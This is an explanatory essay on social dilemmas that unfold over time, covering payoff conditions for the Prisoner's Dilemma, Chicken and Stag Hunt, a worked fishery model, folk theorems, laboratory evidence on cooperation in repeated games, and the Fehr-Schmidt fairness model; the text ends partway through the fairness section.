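# Why groups fail in social dilemmas that unfold over time, and whether behavioural economics can explain why people often succeed

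## What a social dilemma is, and what changes when it unfolds over time

In a social dilemma, individual incentives lead the members of a group to an outcome that all of them like less than mutual cooperation. For example, commuters who all prefer to drive cause the traffic jam they sit in, and fishing crews that each catch as much as they can deplete the fish stock they depend on. The psychologist Robyn Dawes was among the first to formally define the term, in 1980, according to *The psychology of social dilemmas*, a review of the field by Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013). Economists, biologists, philosophers and political scientists study the same problem, often under other names.

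Most of the theory rests on a small model in which two players each choose once between two options, and a table gives the payoffs. Fisheries, irrigation systems and shared budgets, by contrast, last for years, and what anyone can take this year depends on what everyone left last year. The small model is still the place to begin, because researchers test the longer situations against the same conditions.

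### The four payoffs

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, which here means to serve oneself at the other's expense. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen to a player. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, call such a table a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

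1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. Cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being the victim.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first is greed: exploiting a cooperator pays more than joining him. The second is fear: against a defector, it is better to defect too.

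The third condition rules out games in which two players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. If R is 3, S is 0 and T is 10, for example, taking turns would earn each player an average of 5 a round, compared with 3 if both cooperated. Some writers leave this condition out of the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) treats it as optional.

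The fourth condition separates the three classic games. These are the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed? | Fear? | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

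An outcome is "stable" if it is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player gains by changing only his own choice. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) lists the same equilibria for the three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is the dominant choice, and the player doesn't need to guess what the partner will do or know what the partner stands to gain. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve, because swerving gives him 1 and crashing gives him 0. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch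 something smaller alone. Neither gains by betraying a partner who turns up, so the only problem is that the partner may not turn up.

Not everyone counts all three games as dilemmas. Dawes required a dominant selfish choice, which leaves only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Lange and colleagues relax that requirement because in Chicken and the Stag Hunt (which they call the Assurance or Trust Dilemma) the selfish option is still tempting at times, and everyone still loses if all choose it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) counts all three, but calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a "strict" dilemma, because cooperating always lowers the cooperator's own payoff, and the other two "partial" ones. Researchers who study learning agents have kept the four inequalities. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses them unchanged, and *Fairness over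 Equality* (2026) adapts them to players whose payoffs differ, requiring that greed hold for both players or fear hold for both.

The broad definition is more useful here, but the dilemmas it covers need different solutions. Trusting a partner to cooperate removes the reason to defect in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What "collective irrationality" means

The mathematician Anatol Rapoport put numbers to the prisoners' story in his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*. If neither man confesses, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five. Each man reasons that confessing is better for him whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years when they could have served one. Rapoport calls the prisoners individually rational and "collectively not rational". He adds that letting them talk would not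 solve the problem, because each would then face the same choice in deciding whether to keep their agreement or break it.

"Collective irrationality" is shorthand for a group reaching an outcome that is worse for every member than another it could have reached, although each member chose well for himself. A society does not itself deliberate and make mistakes, so the title of the sourcebook that Barry and Hardin (1982) edited, *Rational Man and Irrational Society?*, is rightly a question. The members have not miscalculated, and they need not be wicked. Platt (1973), in *Social Traps*, wrote that many stubborn social problems come about "not by stupidity or avarice or immorality" but because the situation works like a trap.

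Groups can fail even when their members agree on the goal. Russell Hardin's *Collective Action* gives the example of a smoggy city whose residents would vote almost unanimously for a law requiring antipollution devices in cars. The same residents might not buy the devices voluntarily, because one car makes no visible difference to the air.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its most careful form. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory about how to act "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims under that theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had. The theory that each person should pursue his own interest fails this test in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It cannot fail the individual version, though. If a man always does what is in fact best for himself, he cannot thereby make things worse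 for himself. The defeat appears only at the level of "all of us", and it depends on the theory's giving different people different aims. A theory that gives everyone one common aim, such as making the outcome best overall, cannot defeat itself this way, Parfit argues: had the group reached the best outcome, every member would have been following the theory. (Whether morality as a whole enjoys this immunity is in dispute. Budolfson (2024) argues that morality, too, is sometimes collectively self-defeating.)

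The three games also fit Parfit's wording to different degrees, because they go wrong in different ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-interest steers both players away from the better outcome. In the Stag Hunt, self-interest can leave them stuck at the worse outcome but doesn't pull them away from the better one, because each hunter is responding sensibly to the other whether they get 1 apiece or 4, which makes both outcomes equilibria. Chicken fits the phrase least well. Its stable outcomes give one player 4, which is more than he would get from mutual cooperation, so they are not worse for everybody. The crash is worse for everybody, but it is not an equilibrium and happens because the players fail to agree on who gives way.

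The payoffs establish only that good individual choices do not guarantee a good joint result. Rapoport also concluded that it is a mistake to identify rationality with the pursuit of self-interest. That does not follow from the payoffs alone, because a prisoner who stays silent out of regard for the pair still serves five years if the other man confesses.

### One choice, many rounds, a changing world

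So far, each player has chosen only once. Such one-shot games are rare outside the laboratory, and theorists add time to them in two quite different ways.

The older one is the repeated game, in which the same two partners play the same table again and again. It is almost as old as the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. In a repeated game, a selfish move may bring retaliation in a later round. Parfit therefore called the name "Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" misleading. The dilemma depends on defecting being certain to be better for oneself, and this is no longer certain when the players do not know how many rounds remain. He concluded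 that true dilemmas between two people are rare, while those among large numbers are common, because one person's choice seldom influences enough of the others in a large group.

In a repeated game, the payoff table never changes. Round fifty offers the same four payoffs as round one, whatever happened in between, and the past matters only because the players remember it. A Markov game drops this assumption. It has a state, meaning the condition of the shared world (the fish in the lake, the water in the reservoir), and each round's choices determine the players' payoffs and alter the state from which the next round starts. A player therefore needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation they can observe. Leibo and colleagues point out that a matrix game is a Markov game with a single state, and they list what it leaves out: real-world cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and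 describes a whole course of conduct more than any single act; people see part of what others are doing while still deciding what to do themselves; and they usually know only part of the state.

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when the long-run payoffs of a cooperative policy and a selfish policy satisfy the four inequalities. A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if the selfish policy gives the highest payoff at first but harms the group later.

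Dilemmas also differ in what cooperation requires. In a public goods dilemma, people contribute to something that all of them share, and a free rider enjoys it without contributing. In a commons dilemma, people gain by using up something that all of them share, and cooperating means taking less. Psychologists call these "give some" and "take some" dilemmas, or fences and traps. A fence is a small personal burden that keeps people from doing what would help the group, and a trap is a personal gain that draws them into what harms it. Van Lange and colleagues further divide each type by whether the harm is immediate or delayed. Among public goods dilemmas, a town whose residents won't chip in for fireworks loses the show at once, while a company whose employees never do more than their job descriptions demand loses its good atmosphere slowly. Among commons dilemmas, drivers clog the road the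 same morning, while a fishing crew may not notice for years that the fish have gone.

The delay itself also does harm, because it makes it harder to learn which acts caused a result. Platt, who worked with B. F. Skinner's behaviourist psychology, noted that a reward that comes within seconds can be traced to the act that earned it, but a result that comes much later could be due to any of thousands of earlier acts. A fishing crew that finds its lake empty may not know which of its catches were too large.

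### Two fishers and one stock

A small fishery shows how much depends on the state. Two fishers share a lake for three seasons. It starts with 8 units of fish, the most it can hold. A greedy fisher takes half of the opening stock every season. A restrained fisher takes a quarter of it in each of the first two seasons and half in the last, since there is no future to save for. Between seasons, the remaining stock grows by a factor of 1.5, up to the limit of 8.

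If both are greedy, each takes 4 in the first season and the lake is empty. If both are restrained, they take 2 each and leave 4, which grows to 6; they take 1.5 each and leave 3, which grows to 4.5; and they share that equally. If one is greedy and the other restrained, only 2 units survive the first season. The catches come to this:

| | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
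| Each of two restrained fishers | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | R = 5.75 |
| A greedy fisher beside a restrained one | 4 | 1.5 | 0.56 | T = 6.06 |
| A restrained fisher beside a greedy one | 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | S = 3.31 |
| Each of two greedy fishers | 4 | 0 | 0 | P = 4 |

All four conditions hold, and both greed (6.06 against 5.75) and fear (4 against 3.31) are present. Over its whole length, the fishery is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player who had to commit to one of the two policies in advance would choose the greedy one.

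Suppose the fish breed faster, so that whatever is left doubles by the next season. Two restrained fishers leave 4 units after each of the first two seasons and find 8 at the start of the next. Each catches 2, 2 and 4, so R is 8. A greedy fisher beside a restrained one catches 4, 2 and 1, so T is 7. The restrained one catches 2, 1 and 1, so S is 4, and P is still 4. Greed is no longer a reason to take more, because T is below R, and neither is fear, because S equals P, so the dilemma is gone. But the first season looks the same as it did when the fish bred slowly, with the greedy fisher catching 4 and the restrained one 2. An observer who drew up a payoff table from that season alone would wrongly conclude that the faster-breeding lake holds the same temptation as the slower one.

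Other growth rates produce different games. For a growth factor g between 1 and 2, the totals are R = 2 + g + g², T = 4 + g + g²/4, S = 2 + g/2 + g²/4 and P = 4. Greed disappears once g passes about 1.63, but fear lasts until g reaches 2. Between those two values, the fishers are in a Stag Hunt. Much faster growth brings greed back, because the lake refills to its limit so easily that restrained fishers waste some of the growth.

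| Growth factor | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.75 | 6.06 | 3.31 | 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.8 | 7.04 | 6.61 | 3.71 | 4 | Stag Hunt |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | no dilemma |
| 3 | 8 | 9.25 | 5.75 | 4 | Chicken |

The fishers, their policies and their first-season catches are the same in every row. How the resource regrows decides which game they are playing.

Whether the fishers face a dilemma also depends on how patient they are. In the totals above, a fish caught in season three is worth as much as one caught in season one. Suppose instead that the fishers have a discount factor of 0.8, so that a fish is worth four fifths as much each season as it was the season before. In the lake where the fish double, R then falls to 6.16 and T to 6.24, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

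The example is also simpler than real life because it allows only two policies. In the same lake, without discounting, a fisher could hold back in season one and take half the fish in season two. Beside a neighbour who always holds back, he would land 2, 4 and 2, for a total of 8. That is the same as if he had always held back too, but his neighbour's total would drop from 8 to 6. So whether a fishery counts as a dilemma depends partly on which courses of action we compare. The fishers in the example also don't react to each other, whereas a real fisher who saw his neighbour take half the fish might change his plans for the next season.

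### The prediction of ruin, and the groups that escape it

Two works from the 1960s turned this reasoning into a prediction. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to the common assumption, rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and on how to reach it. He made exceptions for groups that use coercion or give separate rewards only to those who help. He also argued that small groups may provide some of the shared good, though usually less than would be best for them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis" (Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*), a label that leaves out most of Olson's exceptions.

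The biologist Garrett Hardin (not Russell Hardin, who made the argument about smog) made a similar prediction about the commons in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman considers adding one more animal to an open pasture. He keeps the whole gain from the animal, nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is gone. Hardin's figures need a correction, because the group would break even if the total damage were only 1. With n herdsmen and a total damage of L per extra animal, the group loses while the owner gains only if L is larger than 1 but smaller than n. Hardin also applied the argument to pollution. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

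He later narrowed the claim. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an encyclopedia article for Econlib, he says that a commons inevitably ends in ruin only if it is unmanaged and the resource is scarce. He mentions English pastures that survived because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. He also mentions the Hutterites, a religious community with common property, where shame keeps people contributing as long as a colony has fewer than about 150 members.

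Those are cases of success, and there are many more. Platt reports that when student volunteers at the University of Michigan played thousands of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money, the pairs tended to settle into either steady cooperation or steady conflict, and which one seemed to depend on the first few plays. Outside the laboratory, Ostrom documented communities that had maintained shared resources for generations. The theory of the one-shot game explains the conflict but has trouble explaining the cooperation, and there are five main explanations of what it misses.

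The first explanation is long-run self-interest: people who will meet again hold back because they would lose more later than they would gain from being greedy today. The second is that people care about fairness and what others receive, so the payoffs in the table are not the ones they are weighing. The third is that many contributors are confused about where their interest lies and stop contributing as they work it out. The fourth is that groups use rules, talk and norms to monitor their members and punish the greedy, which changes the game itself. The last is that cooperation over time is a skill that people or machines must learn, and they can fail at it even when they would gain from it.

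## The view that long-run self-interest explains cooperation

People who expect to meet again can cooperate without liking each other. OPEC's members, for example, agree to limit their oil output, although each could earn more by exceeding its quota while the others kept to theirs. Amir and Nannerup (2000) note in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* that OPEC has often struggled to make members comply, and that Saudi Arabia and others have sometimes retaliated against prolonged overproduction, leaving the market with a glut. Affection among members does not plausibly explain whatever restraint the cartel manages.

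Explaining cooperation by long-run self-interest requires no motive beyond the one that creates the dilemma. It also leads to predictions that experiments can test. People should cooperate more when they are more likely to meet again, and they should stop when they know they will not. How generous they are should have little effect on whether they cooperate.

### How much future is enough

Suppose two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and after every round they play each other again with probability δ (delta). For a player who cares only about expected earnings, δ works like a discount factor, because the next round's payoff arrives only with probability δ.

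Suppose both players follow a strategy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

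δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/3. A game with a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round lasts only one and a half rounds on average, so selfish people can cooperate even when they expect the game to be short. The threat is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each plan is a best reply to the other after every possible history of play, including histories that the plans would never produce.

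But the calculation assumes that each player is sure the other will start by cooperating. Someone who cooperates with a defector gets S in the first round, and S does not appear in the formula at all. A more cautious player might think it equally likely that the partner will play Grim or will always defect. These are the expected totals:

| | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
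| Play Grim | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Averaging across each row, Grim does at least as well when

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

which is 1/2 for these payoffs. Above that value cooperation is "risk dominant", or in plainer words the safer bet. Between 1/3 and 1/2, two selfish players can sustain cooperation, but each needs to be fairly confident in the other before trying. If δ is 0.4, a player should cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that his partner will play Grim. If δ is 0.9, a chance of 6% is enough.

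### The folk theorem, and what a changing stock does to it

Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that a long future makes possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than he could guarantee himself if the others tried to minimise his payoff. In the game above, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation in every round if both players are patient. Two patient players could also sustain an arrangement in which one always cooperates and the other defects every fourth round. The exploited player would average 2.25, which is still better than the 1 he would get if cooperation broke down.

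Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to Markov games, in which choices also change the state. The extension is not obvious, because players have more ways to cheat. A fisher who takes too much gets a larger catch and also leaves his partner a smaller stock, which affects what retaliation can achieve. Dutta nevertheless found that repeated and Markov games are fundamentally similar when players are very patient.

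The theorem needs conditions on how the state changes. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, proved a version for games in which players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. They assume that no single player can lock the world into some of its states, so the others can always ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future. A lake that one crew could empty for good would violate this assumption, and once the fish were gone, nobody could use future catches to reward restraint or punish greed. Slow change is another difficulty, since a fish stock may take years to recover while crews decide every day how much to catch. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, proved a separate theorem for games in which players act more and more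 often but the state changes no faster.

All these theorems concern what patient people could sustain, but a famous model of fishing shows how they can fail to sustain it. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock. Each takes the other's behaviour into account, but reacts only to the current stock and not to what the other did before. In the version that Amir and Nannerup work through, if the countries leave y fish after a season, the next season opens with y^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Without fishing, the stock would settle at 1. Each country values a catch by its logarithm, so an extra fish matters less when the catch is already large. The countries do not compete on price and affect each other only through the shared stock.

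If the countries managed the stock jointly, together they would take a share 1 − δα of it each season. When each reacts only to the stock, each takes (1 − δα)/(2 − δα). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

| | Share of the stock taken each season | Stock in the long run | Total catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint management | 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Each reacts only to the stock | 71% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

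The rivals take a larger share of a much smaller stock and end up with about a sixth less fish. Each knows its rival will catch 35% of any extra fish next season, so leaving fish in the water is a poor investment.

Impatience is not the cause. As δ approaches 1, the two rivals still take two thirds of the stock between them, when the joint optimum is half. Patience alone therefore does not produce cooperation. The players must also remember what their partners did and respond to it. (Patience can even have the opposite effect on artificial agents that learn by trial and error: Leibo and colleagues found that those giving more weight to the future defected more.)

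Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added memory to the model. His fishers agree on a smaller catch and return to the Great Fish War forever if anyone exceeds it. With α = 0.5, this threat can sustain the joint optimum when δ is above roughly 0.55, and at lower values it can still reduce overfishing. Cave also warned that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

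Amir and Nannerup found that two countries can also reach the joint optimum without threats if both commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches and never look at the stock again. Each country's future catch is then fixed, so it cannot grow in response to the fish that the other leaves behind. The countries do worst when they watch the stock but ignore each other's past conduct. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could demand binding plans, although the result requires that chance events do not affect the fish population and that the countries do not compete on price.

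Whether fishers compete or manage a stock jointly can determine whether the fish survive. Suppose the fish left in the water multiply by a fixed factor r each season, and let δ be the fishers' discount factor. Da Costa (2025), in *Fishing is not an easy game*, shows that when r lies between 1/δ and 2/δ − 1, joint managers let the stock grow while equally patient rivals drive it towards extinction. With δ = 0.9 and r = 1.15, the stock grows by 3.5% a season under joint management and shrinks by about 6% under competition.

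### What people do when the game may continue

Experimenters simulate an open-ended future in the laboratory by having a computer continue the game after each round with a probability that the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978 and found only a modest effect. Cooperation in the first round rose from 19% to 36% as the chance of continuing increased from about 0.1 to 0.9.

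Their participants had little opportunity to learn, however. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, pooled later experiments in which people played many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. The data come from 15 papers, 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. For a game equivalent to the one with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate these rates of cooperation in the first round:

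| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the future, but experienced players respond strongly. The table cannot show whether behaviour changes abruptly at the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, because its estimates come from a smooth curve fitted to many different games. Comparing the games directly is a better test. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. When cooperation was also the safer bet, 56% cooperated. When it was an equilibrium but not the safer bet, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, so the stricter threshold, above which cooperation is the safer bet, is more useful.

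Even the stricter threshold leaves a lot unexplained. Cooperation was the safer choice in two games with the same 7/8 chance of continuing, but 86% of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, which had a much larger penalty for cooperating with a defector. High cooperation appears only when the conditions favour it by a wide margin.

The strategies people use also fit the self-interested account fairly well. Three cover most behaviour: always defecting, Grim, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. In 16 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports strategies, fewer than one person in ten cooperated unconditionally. People do retaliate, as the theory requires, but they are less careful about making their threats credible. Tit-for-tat is not a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a player following it would sometimes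 have to punish when he would earn more by forgiving.

### When everyone knows which round is last

If players know which round is last, self-interest should rule out cooperation entirely. Both players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, since both will defect in the last one whatever happens, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

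People follow this reasoning only partly. In games of fixed length, many cooperate at first, but cooperation falls to nearly zero in the last round. Games that end at random show no such collapse. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared fixed and random endings in games of the same expected length and found that participants cooperated more when the ending was random. Lugovskyy and colleagues did not find higher overall contributions under a random ending in public goods games, but they too saw a steeper fall when people knew which round was last.

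The clearest evidence about motive comes from Reuben and Suetens. They let players choose one action to take if the current round was the last and another if it was not. People cooperated more when the game might go on. Few cooperated in a last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating, which suggests that most of their earlier cooperation was for future gain.

Early cooperation in a game with a known ending is harder to explain. Self-interest can still account for it if a selfish player suspects that his partner is playing tit-for-tat, because he then does better by cooperating until near the end. This is a good explanation, but it depends on at least some people not being the strict calculators the theory assumes, or on others believing that they aren't.

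### Do generous people cooperate more?

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who cannot reward or punish the choice. Giving is therefore a simple measure of generosity. If generosity drives cooperation in repeated games, the people who give should also be the ones who cooperate.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, had the same people play a dictator game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which moves sometimes went wrong. Giving in the dictator game predicted cooperation only when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium. Inequity aversion explained the common strategies no better than a desire for money did, and most participants said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

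The pattern held when later experimenters had 168 people play both long and short repeated games, with a dictator game before and after. About 70% of them gave something in the first dictator game. The givers cooperated more than the others when the chance of another round was 1/8, but not when it was 7/8.

This is good evidence that people do not need generosity to cooperate when the future is long enough. It doesn't show that generous people cooperate for selfish reasons, because kind people and self-interested people would both cooperate in those games. The survey also doesn't find that patient people cooperate more, but this is not much of a problem for a theory about valuing the future. A laboratory game is over within minutes, and the experimenter sets how much the future matters through the chance of another round, so a person's patience about next year has little bearing on their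 choices.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem is both a strength and a weakness of this view. It allows permanent cooperation, permanent defection and many lopsided arrangements in between, but does not predict which will happen. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Fudenberg and Maskin, two of the theorists who developed the theorem, as conceding that "the theory does not make sharp predictions".

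The best reply is to ask how confident a player must be in his partner before cooperating is worthwhile. Experienced players mostly cooperate when a little confidence is enough, and mostly don't when they need a lot. That narrows the predictions considerably, but it makes the outcome depend on what players expect of each other, which experience influences and long-run self-interest does not determine. A player whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game that way, usually with somebody else. The survey suggests that when players start with close to the confidence they need to cooperate, a few early encounters could lead them into very different habits. Platt's report of pairs who settled into lasting cooperation or lasting conflict after their first few plays would fit this well.

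People also seem to discover cooperation more by trying it than by working it out in advance. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, had students write complete sets of if-then rules to play the repeated game for them, and gave them ten minutes to prepare the first set. Some could revise their rules for free during a game, while others had to pay. Both groups began with rules that favoured defection, and only those who could revise for free learned to cooperate. Players who could foresee the value of cooperating would not have needed to revise their rules.

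### Large groups

The theory of two-player games gives only limited reason to expect cooperation in fisheries with hundreds of boats. Larger groups can make defection more tempting, and they also make trust harder. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed an experiment to isolate the problem of trust. Players in groups of two to nine earned payoffs that depended on the fraction of the others who cooperated. The payoffs when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected and when only one player defected were the same in every group, so the minimum δ for a cooperative equilibrium did not change with group size.

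The threshold at which cooperation becomes the safer bet did change. A player who follows Grim gets lasting cooperation only if everyone else does the same. If each of the others is equally likely to play Grim or to defect, the chance of that is 1/2 with one partner and 1/256 with eight. For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, their formula becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + (1/2)^(N − 2)),

where N is the number of players. A pair needs an expected game length of 2 rounds, a group of four needs 5, and a group of nine needs 129. The equilibrium threshold remains 1/3 throughout.

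Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session, but larger groups did not. The games were so likely to continue that cooperation counted as the safer choice in groups of every size, yet the larger groups mostly defected. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its magnitude. Allowing people to choose intermediate levels of cooperation sharply reduced cooperation, which is discouraging because real fishers can always take a little more.

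This may not apply to every large group. The players knew how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they could retaliate only against the whole group. In public goods experiments, most of which have a fixed number of rounds, larger groups do not always cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups contributed more. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

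Who meets whom matters a good deal. In theory, even anonymous strangers who change partners every round can sustain cooperation in a small enough group, because one defection would set off others that eventually harm the first defector. Duffy and Ochs tested this with groups of 6 and 14 people, and cooperation declined much as it does in one-shot games. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of 4, although their payoffs would have produced a fair amount anyway. Schwartz and colleagues found that telling people about their partners' past behaviour raised cooperation substantially.

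### Poor monitoring

Retaliation works only if people can tell who has defected. If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection, two players who both follow Grim will eventually stop cooperating, even though neither has cheated.

People cope with moderate noise better than this suggests. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse one choice in eight. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended. Many became slower to punish or quicker to forgive, and 74% used tit-for-tat or more elaborate strategies that begin with cooperation, compared with 47% in a game without errors. Aoyagi and colleagues gave each player a private signal of their partner's move, which was wrong one time in ten. In the later games, 61% opened by cooperating, compared with 65% of those who saw every move correctly.

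Players cooperate less when they have very poor information about what others did. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, 78% of players cooperated in the first round when the signal was right nine times in ten, but only 44% did when it was right six times in ten. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43% would have cooperated in a one-shot game with the same payoffs, so the prospect of future rounds apparently added nothing with the less accurate signal. A fishing crew might be in much the same position if it can see only that the stock is falling, and cannot tell whether the cause is a neighbour's overfishing or a bad breeding season.

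### Cooperation when there is no future

Some people cooperate even when they know they will never meet their partner again. In the six sets of one-shot games that Dal Bó and Fréchette include, between 5% and 42% of participants still cooperated in their seventh game. The threat of retaliation cannot explain this, because each game lasted only one round.

One defence of this view is that people bring habits from daily life, where they usually meet again, and need time to see that the laboratory is different. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 34% in the first game to 14% in the seventh, which supports this defence. But it was still 17% in the fifteenth, so experience had not removed it. Under the same conditions, giving in a dictator game predicts who cooperates, which suggests that at least some of the people who continue to cooperate do so because they care what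 happens to their partner.

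## The view that people care about fairness and other people's payoffs

Economists say people have social preferences when they care about what others earn or intend as well as about their own earnings. A game whose money payoffs make it a Prisoner's Dilemma could be a different game for people with these preferences.

If stated loosely, the idea that people care about fairness and other people's payoffs can explain anything, because a theorist can always suppose a taste for whatever people did. It also has to explain why people often behave selfishly. For example, most people reject a stingy offer from a single bargaining partner but accept very lopsided deals in competitive markets, and most contribute nothing in the last round of a public goods game. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) tried to explain all of this with one formula and one mix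 of selfish and fair-minded people.

### The formula

Suppose player i earns xᵢ and the other player earns xⱼ. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term is the player's own money. If the other player earns more, the formula subtracts α (alpha) times the gap, and if the other player earns less, it subtracts β (beta) times the gap. Economists often call α the envy weight and β the guilt weight. Both weights are zero for a selfish person.

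Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or hands it over, because handing it over narrows the gap by two dollars. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 will pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, since a person with a β of 1 would burn money to reduce his lead. They also assume that β is never larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, but argue that leaving them out makes little difference in the games they study.

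In a group of n people, each person compares his payoff with every other member's, adds up the losses from inequality and divides by n − 1. He does not care about inequality among the others. Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs as the standard of fairness. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and get their roles by chance, but less obviously so for fishers who own boats of different sizes.

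### A Prisoner's Dilemma between fair-minded people

Here are a player's utilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

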